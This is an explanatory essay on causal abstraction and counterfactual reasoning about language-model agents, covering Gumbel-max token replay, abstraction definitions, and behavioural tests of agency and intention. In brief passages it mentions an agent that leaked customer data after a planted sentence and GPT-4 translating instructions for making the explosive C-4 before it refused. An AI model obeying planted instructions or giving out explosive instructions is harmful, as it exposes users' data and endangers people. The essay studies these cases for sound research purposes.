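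In one scene, the agent chose option 0, which caused physical harm. In a second scene, the abstract method raised the probability of the options that led to physical harm, while token replay raised the probability of option 0 because it had the same number. An appendix gives more examples for the abstractions manipulation, physical harm and killing. Pona and colleagues present these as illustrations and report no success rate across the games.

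The annotations are fixed for each scene and choice, so the noise on $Y$ has no effect. Under the equations as written, the probabilities should have matched the rerun prediction. They didn't, so the actual computation must have used some other noise, perhaps like the revised version above.

The comparison was also slightly biased against token replay. The second scene had an option that the first lacked, so there was no noise value to reuse for it, and Pona and colleagues set the value to zero. Gumbel noise averages about 0.58, so this put the new option at a small disadvantage. Drawing a fresh value would have avoided the problem.

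The second task used GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019, to continue 250 biographies from their first eight tokens. The intervention edited the model's internal activations so that those for men's biographies had the same mean and covariance as those for women's. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that this kind of edit can also change people's professions, so Pona and colleagues used profession as the abstraction, with a classifier trained to recognise 28 professions. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85.

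The third task started from Reddit comments in the GoEmotions dataset. Pona and colleagues replaced the last token of each prompt with the model's most likely alternative and used the emotion of the continuation as the abstraction. They tested GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. The emotion classifier was less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.63.

For both text tasks, they counted how often the most likely category after the change differed from the original category, and how often the original category was more probable than in a plain rerun. Each cell below lists the abstract method first and token replay second.

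| Task and model | Source of categories | Category changed | Original category more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | Classifier | 4% / 40% | 98% / 59% |
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | Discovered topics | 12% / 38% | 98% / 73% |
| Reddit, GPT-2 XL | Classifier | 2% / 32% | 96% / 68% |
| Reddit, GPT-2 XL | Discovered topics | 27% / 54% | 87% / 48% |
| Reddit, Llama-3.2-1B | Classifier | 5% / 37% | 97% / 67% |
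| Reddit, Llama-3.2-1B | Discovered topics | 41% / 67% | 75% / 47% |

The abstract method did better in every row, but its results were weaker with discovered topics, especially on Reddit comments. With Llama, the topic changed in 41% of cases even though the method was meant to preserve it. Short comments may be hard to sort into topics, or the edited prompts may have made some of the original topics unlikely.

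For the discovered topics on Reddit in the same table, token replay made the original topic more probable in only 47–48% of cases, which is roughly chance. Reusing the noise can keep some of the original wording, but here it seems to have preserved almost nothing about the topic.

### What the scores reward

These scores measure how well a method preserves a category, and the abstract method conditions on that category, so we should expect it to score best. A program that repeatedly reran the model and kept only continuations with the original label would get a nearly perfect score without any causal model.

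The remaining measure, *semantic tightness*, is the average similarity between continuations generated from the same starting point. The abstract method's continuations were more alike than those from token replay in 72–82% of comparisons. We'd expect this too from a method that favours a single profession or emotion. Greater similarity isn't evidence of accuracy, because the true range of things a model might have written could be wide.

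One of the published biographies shows how much the results depend on the classifier. The prompt begins with "Also a traditional reporter, this New Jersey", and the original continuation describes a journalist. After token replay, the subject has a law degree, edits a weekly column and contributes to the Huffington Post. The classifier labelled this person an attorney, but many readers would still say journalist. The abstract method produced a television reporter who has worked "on eight continents", which kept the original label. However, many ordinary reruns would probably have described a journalist too, because the prompt contains the word "reporter". Pona and colleagues don't report how often the category changed in ordinary reruns, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from using the observed text.

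They did check whether keeping the profession undid the intervention by steering the text back toward men. This rarely happened, and the two methods produced similar mixes of male and female pronouns. This check doesn't depend on the preserved category.

No experiment could compare the abstract method's output with the true counterfactual, because there is no agreed truth about what kind of act would have occurred. Token replay with recorded noise has a definite target, the program's own output. The abstract method lacks such a target, so it needs another standard of success, and preserving the label is a weak one.

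*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) deals with models that predict how an environment will develop. It argues that without a well-calibrated inference about the hidden circumstances, a supposed counterfactual is "only conditional generation with causal language attached". For example, asking a model for another biography of a journalist is conditional generation. The result is a counterfactual only if the first biography reveals something that would also have influenced the second.

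The models are also very different from the agents that people now need to explain. All three have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and two of the three tasks involve completing text. The largest practical burden that Pona and colleagues mention is drawing many samples from the model. Sampling would take much longer for an agent that spends an hour on each run, and someone would still have to decide what the whole run meant.

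### Does caution cause the agent to hide?

If $Y$ counts an act as cautious whenever the agent hides or runs, then "It hid because it was cautious" means only that the agent hid because it hid or ran. In the equation for $Y$, the action determines the label, so changing the label couldn't change the action.

According to Beckers, it should make sense to set any two variables in a realistic causal model separately, in any combination, which rules out variables whose meanings are logically connected. The action and its label don't meet this condition, because nobody can make the agent walk up to the lion and also make that same act cautious.

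The revised noise model avoids the circularity by assuming that the agent first decides to be cautious and then chooses how. Some agents may work like this. However, a model that picks its action directly and has it labelled afterwards can produce exactly the same frequencies, so this order is an extra assumption about how the agent works.

Even when the method explains nothing, it can still usefully predict what kind of act to expect. One example is the agent that leaked customer data in 60% of runs with a planted sentence and 5% without it. Its emails may all be worded differently, but $Y$ can record only whether the agent leaked. After an observed leak, the revised method gives an 8% chance that the agent would have leaked without the planted sentence. An investigator could get this figure from reruns alone, because it is the upper limit set by the two leak rates.

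### When one cautious act is evidence for another

Sometimes seeing the agent hide from the bear should change the prediction for the lion. Suppose a company runs two versions of the agent under one name, and each handles half the traffic. Version A is cautious in 90% of runs in the woods and 50% in the jungle, and version B in 30% and 10%. The averages are still 60% in the woods and 30% in the jungle.

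If we see the agent being cautious in the woods, the probability that it is version A rises from 50% to 75%. The probability that this agent would have been cautious in the jungle is then

$$0.75 \times 0.50 + 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.40$$

This is between the rerun figure of 0.30 and the 0.50 from Gumbel-max noise. It requires no assumption about how the noise on caution carries over, because the version is a real difference between agents that persists from one scene to the other. A prompt instruction hidden from the observer would have the same effect. The company could also check the prediction by looking up the version and rerunning it in the jungle.

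Beckers requires noise terms to stand for properties that we understand and know to exist. The token noise in a Gumbel-max sampler qualifies, because the computer actually generates those numbers. But an ordinary language model has no random number that represents the agent's caution. If the observer already knows the agent's version and its full prompt, Beckers's account gives the same prediction as a rerun, so the agent that hid from the bear would face the lion with probability 0.70.

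## What must a simplified causal model satisfy to be true of the detailed system?

A causal model with three variables, such as the scene, the agent's caution and the outcome, could be true of a language model agent even though it leaves out almost everything about the agent, including the wording of its prompt, its sampler and its weights. Similarly, people can know that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure without tracking its molecules.

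The *low-level model* is the detailed description of the system, and the *high-level model* is the simplified one. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the low-level model when interventions on the low-level model have, after translation into high-level terms, the effects that the high-level model predicts. Researchers have defined this relation in several ways, and some bad high-level models satisfy the looser definitions.

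### Two routes to one answer

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defined an *exact transformation*, and later work builds on this definition. It uses a map $\tau$ that turns each complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model, and a map $\omega$ that turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one.

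Suppose an experimenter edits an agent's prompt to mention that a mistake could hurt patients. One way to find the effect is to run the agent many times on the edited prompt and use $\tau$ to translate each run into "refused" or "complied". The other is to use $\omega$ to translate the edit into "set stakes to high", and then calculate the refusal rate in the high-level model. The transformation is exact if both routes give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention $i$:

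$$\tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big) = P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

On the left we intervene and then translate, and on the right we translate and then intervene. The list of allowed interventions is part of the claim. Rubenstein and colleagues give several examples of exact transformations and point out that each would no longer be exact if more interventions were allowed.

They also put two conditions on $\omega$. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so the high-level model can't include changes that nobody could make in the detailed system. $\omega$ must also preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention does everything another does and also fixes further variables, the same must be true of their translations.

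One example shows why order matters. Two low-level variables always cancel out, so their sum is 0 in every undisturbed run. The high-level model wrongly has the sum vary at random, but the probabilities can be made to match by translating "do nothing" as "set the sum to 0". The equation then holds for every allowed intervention, even though the high-level model represents an undisturbed system as one that has been intervened on.

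### Setting cholesterol to medium

Doctors once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, but experiments with different diets gave conflicting results. The current view is that one type, LDL, raises the risk and another, HDL, lowers it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use invented numbers to show what goes wrong when a model contains only the total.

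| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Suppose 48% of people in an imaginary population have heart disease. If a diet sets someone's total cholesterol to medium, their chance of heart disease becomes 10% or 80%, depending on how the diet does it, so the same instruction could help or harm. Observing people who already have medium cholesterol doesn't reveal the effect of either diet, because about 61% of them have heart disease.

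Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention *ambiguous*. They think the honest response is to give both numbers, assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out the intervention, or answer "can't tell". A randomized trial would instead produce a single number that depended on the diet it happened to use, and no one could detect that dependence from the trial's results.

In a variant of the example, both routes to medium cholesterol give a 0.3 chance of heart disease, so the intervention has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease is still indefinite, because that disease depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 0.9 or 0.2 depending on the HDL level. A variable can therefore be good enough for predicting one outcome but not another.

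Agents raise the same problem. Suppose one prompt mentions patients who could be hurt and another mentions a large sum of money that could be lost. An investigator describes both as setting "stakes" to "high", but the agent refuses 90% of the time after the first and 30% of the time after the second. The high-level model must have a single refusal rate for "set stakes to high", so it can't match both prompts. The average of the two rates, 60%, is correct only for an experiment that uses the prompts equally often. If nine prompts in ten were about patients, the average would be 84%.

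The investigator could drop one kind of prompt from the allowed interventions, or split the variable "stakes" into danger to people and risk of losing money. Merging variables is safe when the differences between them don't affect the outcome. For instance, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in certain linear systems, the average of a group of causes can replace the group if each cause has the same total effect.

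### Closing the loopholes

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformations are too easy to find, partly because a convenient probability distribution can hide a real difference between two models.

The two drug models from Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this. In the first model the drug does nothing, while in the second it saves half of the patients and kills the rest. Because the hidden coin toss is fair, the survival rates match and each model is an exact transformation of the other. If the drug in the second model instead saved 90% of patients and killed the other 10%, that model would predict 90% survival with the drug and 10% without it. The first model could not match those figures, whatever the bias of its coin.

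Beckers and Halpern's *uniform transformation* rules this out. For every distribution of the low-level noise, some distribution of the high-level noise must make the two routes agree.

They also object that $\omega$ is chosen separately from $\tau$, which can hide differences between the interventions available at the two levels. In their stricter notions, $\tau$ alone determines which interventions correspond. They illustrate the general idea with an election in which 99 people vote on a proposition after seeing some of a campaign's advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each voter, while the high-level model has only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 and the winning side.

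Forcing voter 3 to vote yes leaves the first group's total anywhere from 1 to 33, so it doesn't correspond to setting the total to any particular number. Forcing all 33 votes so that 20 are yes does correspond to setting the total to 20, and it doesn't matter which 20 people vote yes, because only the total affects the result. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the general rule that a low-level intervention translates into a high-level one only if the states still possible under the first translate into exactly the states still possible under the second.

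Each notion in this table adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Notion | Added requirement |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two routes agree for the given noise distributions |
| Uniform transformation | They can be made to agree for every distribution of the low-level noise |
| Abstraction | $\tau$ determines which interventions correspond |
| Strong abstraction | Every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart |
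| Constructive abstraction | Each high-level variable summarizes its own separate group of low-level variables |

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also shows that exact transformation is a weak requirement. A high-level model can satisfy it while omitting a real causal link, and $\tau$ can swap values that have equal probabilities even if the swap makes no causal sense.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice. They conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive under minor technical conditions. However, *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes some strong abstractions that are not constructive.

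### A circuit in a small network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of constructive abstraction small enough to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

The high-level model is a circuit of XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate $B_1$ compares inputs 1 and 2, gate $B_2$ compares inputs 3 and 4, and gate $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

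The low-level model is a neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces a negative result with 0. If the inputs are $x_1$ to $x_4$, the first hidden layer is $h_1$ to $h_4$ and the second is $k_1$ to $k_4$, the sums are:

| Unit | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1 - x_2$ | $(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)$ |
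| 2 | $x_2 - x_1$ | $(h_3 + h_4) - (h_1 + h_2)$ |
| 3 | $x_3 - x_4$ | $h_1 + h_2$ |
| 4 | $x_4 - x_3$ | $h_3 + h_4$ |

The sum for the output is $k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4$.

(The last two weights must be negative. With +0.99, the input (1,0,1,0) would produce 1.98 instead of 0 and the network would give the wrong answer.)

To translate the network's state into the circuit's, we set $B_1$ to 1 if the first two units of the first hidden layer are equal, and $B_2$ to 1 if the other two are equal. We set $C$ to 1 if the network's output is 0 or less. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

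On the input (1,0,1,1), the first hidden layer is (1,0,0,0), the second is (1,0,1,0), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to $C=0$. The circuit also gives $C=0$, because the first pair of inputs differs and the second pair matches. The next two rows keep the same input but overwrite the first two hidden units.

| First two hidden units | Network output | $C$, translated from the network | $C$, predicted by the circuit |
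|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), unchanged | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| set to (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| set to (5,5) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Setting the units to (0,0) or (5,5) makes them equal, which corresponds to setting $B_1$ to 1. The circuit predicts that the answer will flip in both cases, but it flips only for (0,0).

The reason is that the network never checks whether the two units are equal. Within each pair, both units have the same outgoing weights, so only their sum matters. If the sums for the two pairs are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the output is

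$$\max\big(0,\ |s_1-s_2| - 0.99\,(s_1+s_2)\big)$$

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The output is 0 if the sums are equal and 0.01 if they aren't, so the circuit gives the correct output for all 16 inputs. It is also correct under every intervention that gives the hidden units values they could have had on some such input. But the hidden values (5,5) have a sum of 10, which no such input produces, and even (1,1), with a sum of 2, breaks the match.

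Geiger and colleagues therefore define the translation only for values that the network produces on real inputs. Researchers use these same values in *interchange interventions*, which copy part of a network's activations from one input to another. With this limit, the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, but the abstraction does not cover what happens if someone writes arbitrary numbers into the hidden layer.

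The limit matters for agents too. A model of an agent's caution might hold for every prompt users write but fail for a string an attacker has optimized. The model could still be accurate for ordinary use, but a security team would need to know that its allowed interventions exclude the attacker's string.

(The weights in this network are chosen by hand. Trained networks usually spread a variable across many units that also encode other things, so Geiger and colleagues allow researchers to re-express the activations before grouping them. Which re-expressions to allow is disputed.)

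### Nearly true models

An agent's refusal rates will almost never match a simple model exactly. Approximate abstraction relaxes the equation so that the two routes only have to come within some distance $\varepsilon$ of each other:

$$d\Big(\tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big),\ P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}\Big) < \varepsilon$$

A common choice for $d$ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a choice between refusing and complying, it is the absolute difference between the refusal rates.

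*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) starts from Beckers and Halpern's stricter notions rather than from exact transformations, which it describes as too flexible. This seems sensible, because allowing some error makes a test easier to pass, and the test for an exact transformation was already too easy.

For the two high-stakes prompts, the best single prediction is a refusal rate of 0.6, which is wrong by 0.3 for each prompt. If the true rates were 0.62 and 0.58, the error would be only 0.02, which most people would accept. But the average error and the largest error can favor different models. Suppose nine out of ten high-stakes prompts lead to refusal 90% of the time and the tenth does so 30% of the time. A model that predicts 0.9 for all of them has an average error of 0.06 but is off by 0.6 for the tenth prompt. A model that predicts 0.6 is off by 0.3 for every prompt. The first model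 is better for forecasting ordinary traffic, but the second is better if the tenth prompt is the dangerous one.

It can help to report a simplified model's error as a range. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) do this in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* for causal conclusions carried from one population to another, such as when a therapy tested in city hospitals is then used in a rural region. They look for a single map that translates the effects of all the interventions. If no exact map exists, they use the error of the best approximate map to calculate an interval that contains the true effect, provided the two populations differ by no more than an assumed amount. They also note that several conclusions may each carry over even though no single map carries all of them. Similarly, an agent might fit one simple model of when it refuses and another of when it asks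 for help without fitting any model that combines the two.

Approximation also lets us say that a system has made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the XNOR circuit except on one input, where it treats a differing pair as a matching one. A more complicated circuit with a special rule for that input would fit the network perfectly, but it would count the error as correct behavior. They suggest that the simpler circuit may be the better explanation, partly because simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction.

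### Counterfactuals need more

The two drug models give the same results for every intervention but different counterfactuals. In the model where the drug does nothing, half of the patients would survive both with and without it, while in the other model no patient would survive in both cases. To tell the models apart, we have to compare what would happen to the *same* patient with and without the drug.

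Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, build this comparison into a general definition. They treat an abstraction as a relation between two lists of questions, or *queries*. For each high-level query $Q_H$ and its low-level counterpart $Q_L$,

$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau$$

The small circle means "after", so answering a query with the detailed model and then translating the answer must give the same result as translating the inputs and then answering with the simplified model. This requirement gives constructive abstraction when the queries are about interventions on groups of variables, and *counterfactual abstraction* when they are about counterfactuals. A counterfactual query can cover several situations that share the same noise, so both models must agree on joint probabilities, such as the chance that a patient would survive in both situations. The drug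 models give 1/2 and 0 for that chance, so neither is a counterfactual abstraction of the other.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger notion in which each mechanism of the high-level model must match a particular part of the low-level one. The XNOR circuit meets this condition for the values that the network produces. The first layer of weights implements $B_1$ and $B_2$, and the later layers implement $C$. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions would meet the condition.

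For an agent, counterfactual abstraction requires an account of the sampling noise, which reruns can't provide. Beckers's account of counterfactuals avoids the noise, but a high-level and a low-level model can still disagree about a counterfactual even when they agree on every rerun. Suppose an agent refuses, and we ask what it would have done if the prompt had been reworded without changing the stakes. In the high-level model, the stakes are the only cause of refusal, so on Beckers's account the agent would certainly still have refused. In the low-level model, the prompt has changed, so the reply has to be drawn again, and the agent refuses with probability 0.9.

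### A coin toss by a language model

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) applies these ideas to a language model that simulates a coin. Simmons proposes that a language model simulates something for an observer if the observer's causal model of that thing is an abstraction of the language model.

The observer's model has two variables, the coin's state before the toss and the side it lands on. The state is either heads-causing or tails-causing, each with probability 1/2, and it determines how the coin lands. The low-level model computes the output tokens from its noise, which consists of the prompt and a random number between 0 and 1 for each output token. The observer uses the prompts "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin" equally often, and translates the output "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails.

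If the language model gives each word a probability of 1/2 after all three prompts, and the sampler respects those probabilities, the translated outputs match the observer's coin. Simmons describes several ways to fail:

- The model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51, and the sampler always picks the most likely token. Every toss then comes up heads, at a distance of 0.5 from a fair coin. Sampling in proportion to the probabilities reduces the distance to about 0.01.
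- The model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.9, so the simulated coin is badly biased even with a good sampler.
- The model writes "H" and "T", which the observer's translation doesn't cover. Adding them to the translation fixes the problem without any change to the language model.

The last case shows that a match can fail because the investigator's categories are incomplete. For example, an agent that seems to ignore a warning may have responded with an action that those categories don't include.

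Simmons assumes that the observer never intervenes, so these tests only compare the frequencies of heads and tails. A language model would pass even if it wrote "Heads" only half the time when told to place the coin heads up. If the observer's model includes that intervention, the language model should write "Heads" every time it gets that instruction.

Another way to include interventions is to match the state of the coin to the random number. Suppose the sampler writes "Heads" if the number is below 0.5 and "Tails" otherwise, whichever of the three prompts the observer uses. Numbers below 0.5 then correspond to the heads-causing state, and setting the number to 0.2 corresponds to placing the coin in that state. The match now also covers counterfactuals. If the observer had written "toss" instead of "flip", the coin would have landed the same way.

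This no longer works if "toss a coin" raises the probability of heads to 0.6. A random number of 0.55 then gives tails after "flip" and heads after "toss", so it corresponds to neither state of the coin. The observer would have to include the prompt's wording in the high-level model, even though the wording has nothing to do with coins.

### When only prompts and actions are visible

Simmons's low-level model of a single reply can be extended to an agent. For a closed commercial agent, the extended model consists of the prompts, the sampled text, the commands a program extracts from that text, and the environment's responses. An outside investigator can edit the prompts and, in a test environment, the environment's responses, but can't access the weights or activations.

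In principle, the investigator could learn how to group the details of a prompt instead of guessing. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, look for systems in which many low-level variables affect one another only through a few hidden summaries, called factors. If 20 details of a prompt each affect 10 kinds of action, a full diagram needs 200 arrows. If the details affect the actions only through one factor, the diagram needs 30 arrows, 20 into the factor and 10 out of it.

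Saulus and colleagues prove that, in such systems, the factors form a uniform transformation of the detailed model. To recover the factors from data, they also need an *anchor* condition: each factor must have some low-level variable that influences only that factor, and some variable that is influenced by no other factor. They tested their method on simulated systems with known answers and on a network that does arithmetic. The method doesn't name the factors, so someone still has to decide whether one of them should be called "stakes".

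Variables between the prompt and the action are harder to justify. Suppose that in one model, mentioning patients raises the agent's perceived risk, which makes it refuse, while in another, mentioning patients makes it refuse directly. An investigator who can edit only the prompt can't change perceived risk while keeping the prompt the same. Rubenstein and colleagues require every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, so "set perceived risk to high" can't be an allowed intervention. They also prove that, in a model without causal loops, removing a variable that no allowed intervention directly sets gives an exact transformation. The two models therefore fit all the available experiments equally well, and including perceived risk adds nothing that those experiments could test.

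If the agent writes out its reasoning before it acts, an investigator might be able to edit a sentence such as "this looks risky" and let the agent continue. That would be a real intervention on the written sentence, but treating the sentence as the agent's perception of risk would be a further assumption.

### Does caution qualify?

The abstraction variable $Y$ of Pona and colleagues records what an action means in its context, such as whether it was cautious. A simplified model with $Y$ as an outcome can easily be true of the detailed system. To test this, an investigator changes the scene, labels the resulting actions and compares the frequency of each label with the simplified model's prediction. The prediction can be exact if all prompts that count as the same scene lead to the same rate of caution.

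In a constructive abstraction, $Y$ must also have its own group of low-level variables. $Y$ doesn't have one with a numbered menu, because the label depends on the scene as well as the number. If the scene is also a high-level variable, the two groups overlap. Recording the actions as "hide", "run" and "face the animal" removes the overlap.

This also deals with the objection to $Y$ that nobody can set an action and its label separately. In an abstraction, the label replaces the action, so the high-level model never contains both.

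Using $Y$ as a cause is riskier. Suppose an agent that hides from the bear escapes unharmed 90% of the time, and one that runs escapes unharmed 50% of the time. Making the agent cautious could mean making it hide or making it run, so it has no single effect on the agent's safety, just as setting cholesterol to medium has no single effect on the heart. Caution would have a definite effect only if hiding and running worked equally well.

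Even if $Y$ passes all the tests on interventions, its counterfactuals can be wrong. In the bear and lion example, Gumbel-max noise on the two labels gave an agent that was cautious in the woods a 50% chance of being cautious in the jungle.

Now suppose that the agent actually picks its menu numbers with an ordinary Gumbel-max sampler that reuses the same noise in both scenes. If it hid in the woods, it would certainly have faced the lion. If it ran, it would have run again with probability 0.66 and otherwise faced the lion. Since hiding has a probability of 0.35 and running 0.25, the chance that caution carries over is

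$$\frac{0.35 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.66}{0.60} \approx 0.27$$

For this program, seeing the agent act cautiously in the woods makes caution in the jungle slightly *less* likely than the 30% found in reruns. The model with $Y$ gives the right rate of caution in each scene, but it isn't a counterfactual abstraction of the program.

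## Can beliefs and goals serve as the variables of such a model?

People tend to explain what an agent did by citing its beliefs and goals. They might say that it deleted a folder because it believed the files were scratch work and wanted to free up space. Beliefs, goals and intentions are the usual high-level variables for agents, but they can't be observed directly in a log of commands. Causal researchers therefore define them by how a system's behaviour would change if something else changed.

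### Systems that adapt to new consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. The mouse is an agent because it would start going left if someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left and the mouse could learn this over repeated trials. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it isn't an agent because it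 wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese in a single trial without warning, the mouse will go right as usual, and we can't tell from this whether it is an agent.

The answer also depends on what we count as part of the system. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not a trained policy with frozen weights. Language models are a less clear case because, although their weights are frozen too, they may act differently if told in a prompt that an action now has different consequences.

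*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method gives different results for essentially the same causal model. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent only if the model has extra variables for the rules that govern the mouse's choice, the ice and the cheese. The paper instead proposes a measure of degree, based on how accurately one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

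### Which outcomes did the agent intend?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. Suppose the garage is worth 60 to Bob and the insurance pays 100, so he gains 40 from the fire. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone and gain 100 instead of 40, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still burn the garage, because leaving it alone would gain him nothing, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

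In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent followed, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $U$ the agent's utility. The main condition for intending the outcomes $Y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

On the right side of the inequality, the agent follows the alternative policy while $Y$ is held at the values it would have had under $\pi$. It holds for the insurance money (40 ≤ 100) but not for the car (40 ≤ 0). The money and the car together would also satisfy the inequality, so the definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes does.

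This version requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy under every intervention and would reject an alternative only for something strictly better.

The behavioural test has been tried on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under this test, GPT-4's first answer was intended to get the user to seek medical help. In another demonstration, the system prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 gave hints and stopped once the user had said the word,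 but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

The test gave a less convincing result in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

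The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and supplied new information, and either could have changed the reply. A useful control would mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the guarantee probably didn't cause the original refusal. Each demonstration is also a single conversation, so sampling could account for some of the differences.

### A refused bet

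Even for a perfectly rational agent, behaviour may not reveal what the agent believes and wants. Suppose an agent will pay 10 to enter a bet only if the probability it assigns to winning, times the value it places on the prize, is more than 10. It refuses. Here are two agents that would do so:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of winning | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Value of the prize | 40 | 10 |
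| Value of the bet | 8 (refuses) | 8 (refuses) |
| Value if told the probability is 0.9 | 36 (accepts) | 9 (refuses) |

Changing the price wouldn't tell them apart, because both would pay anything below 8. Unless something changes the belief or the prize separately, a model with one variable, the value of the bet, predicts every choice as well as a model with two.

Telling the agents the probability lets an observer distinguish them, provided they believe it. Suppose agent A only half trusts the experimenter and settles on a probability of 0.55, midway between its original 0.2 and the stated 0.9. The bet is then worth 22 to it. An observer who assumes full trust would wrongly infer that the prize is worth 22/0.9, or about 24, to the agent and that its original belief was about 0.33.

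More experiments can fix this. If the experimenter says that the probability is 0, an agent that fully trusted the experimenter would pay nothing, but agent A would still pay up to 4. That is half of the original 8, so the observer can infer that agent A gives its own belief half the weight, and then recover the correct 0.2 and 40. But this assumes that the agent trusts every stated number equally, and an observer always needs some assumption about how the intervention acts on the belief.

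### How well does past behaviour predict new behaviour?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict about an agent under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its environment and chose the action that this model predicts will give the highest average utility. They also assume that the model is *grounded*, meaning it gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. Finally, they assume that the observer can see those effects, including the utility.

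In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels, and 40% have the first. The system is then used on people taking another drug, which puts them all at the first level. Which treatment will it choose?

| Share of patients with a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| All original patients | 60% | 40% |
| Original patients at the first level | 100% | 50% |
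| Everyone put at the first level, according to model 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone put at the first level, according to model 2 | 40% | 80% |

Both models fit the original data perfectly, yet a system with model 1 would choose A and a system with model 2 would choose B. The data show only how the 40% respond at the first level. The other 60% might all do well or all do badly there, so A's success rate could be anything from 40% to 100%, and B's anything from 20% to 80%. In general, for an action $d$ and an intervention that sets $Z$ to $z$, the system could believe any success rate in the range

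$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) \;\le\; P(Y{=}1 \mid \mathrm{do}(d, z)) \;\le\; P_d(z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_d(z)$$

where $P_d$ refers to the original environment. The observer can rule out an action only if the top of its range is below the bottom of another action's range. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. Whenever it fails, there are two models that fit the data and lead to different choices.

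The range is narrower if the new situation was already common. Suppose a larger share of the original patients had been at the first level, and the success rates at that level were unchanged. Treatment A's lowest possible success rate would equal that share, and treatment B's highest would be 1 minus half of it. If the share were above two thirds, A's lowest rate would exceed B's highest, so the observer could be certain that the system would choose A.

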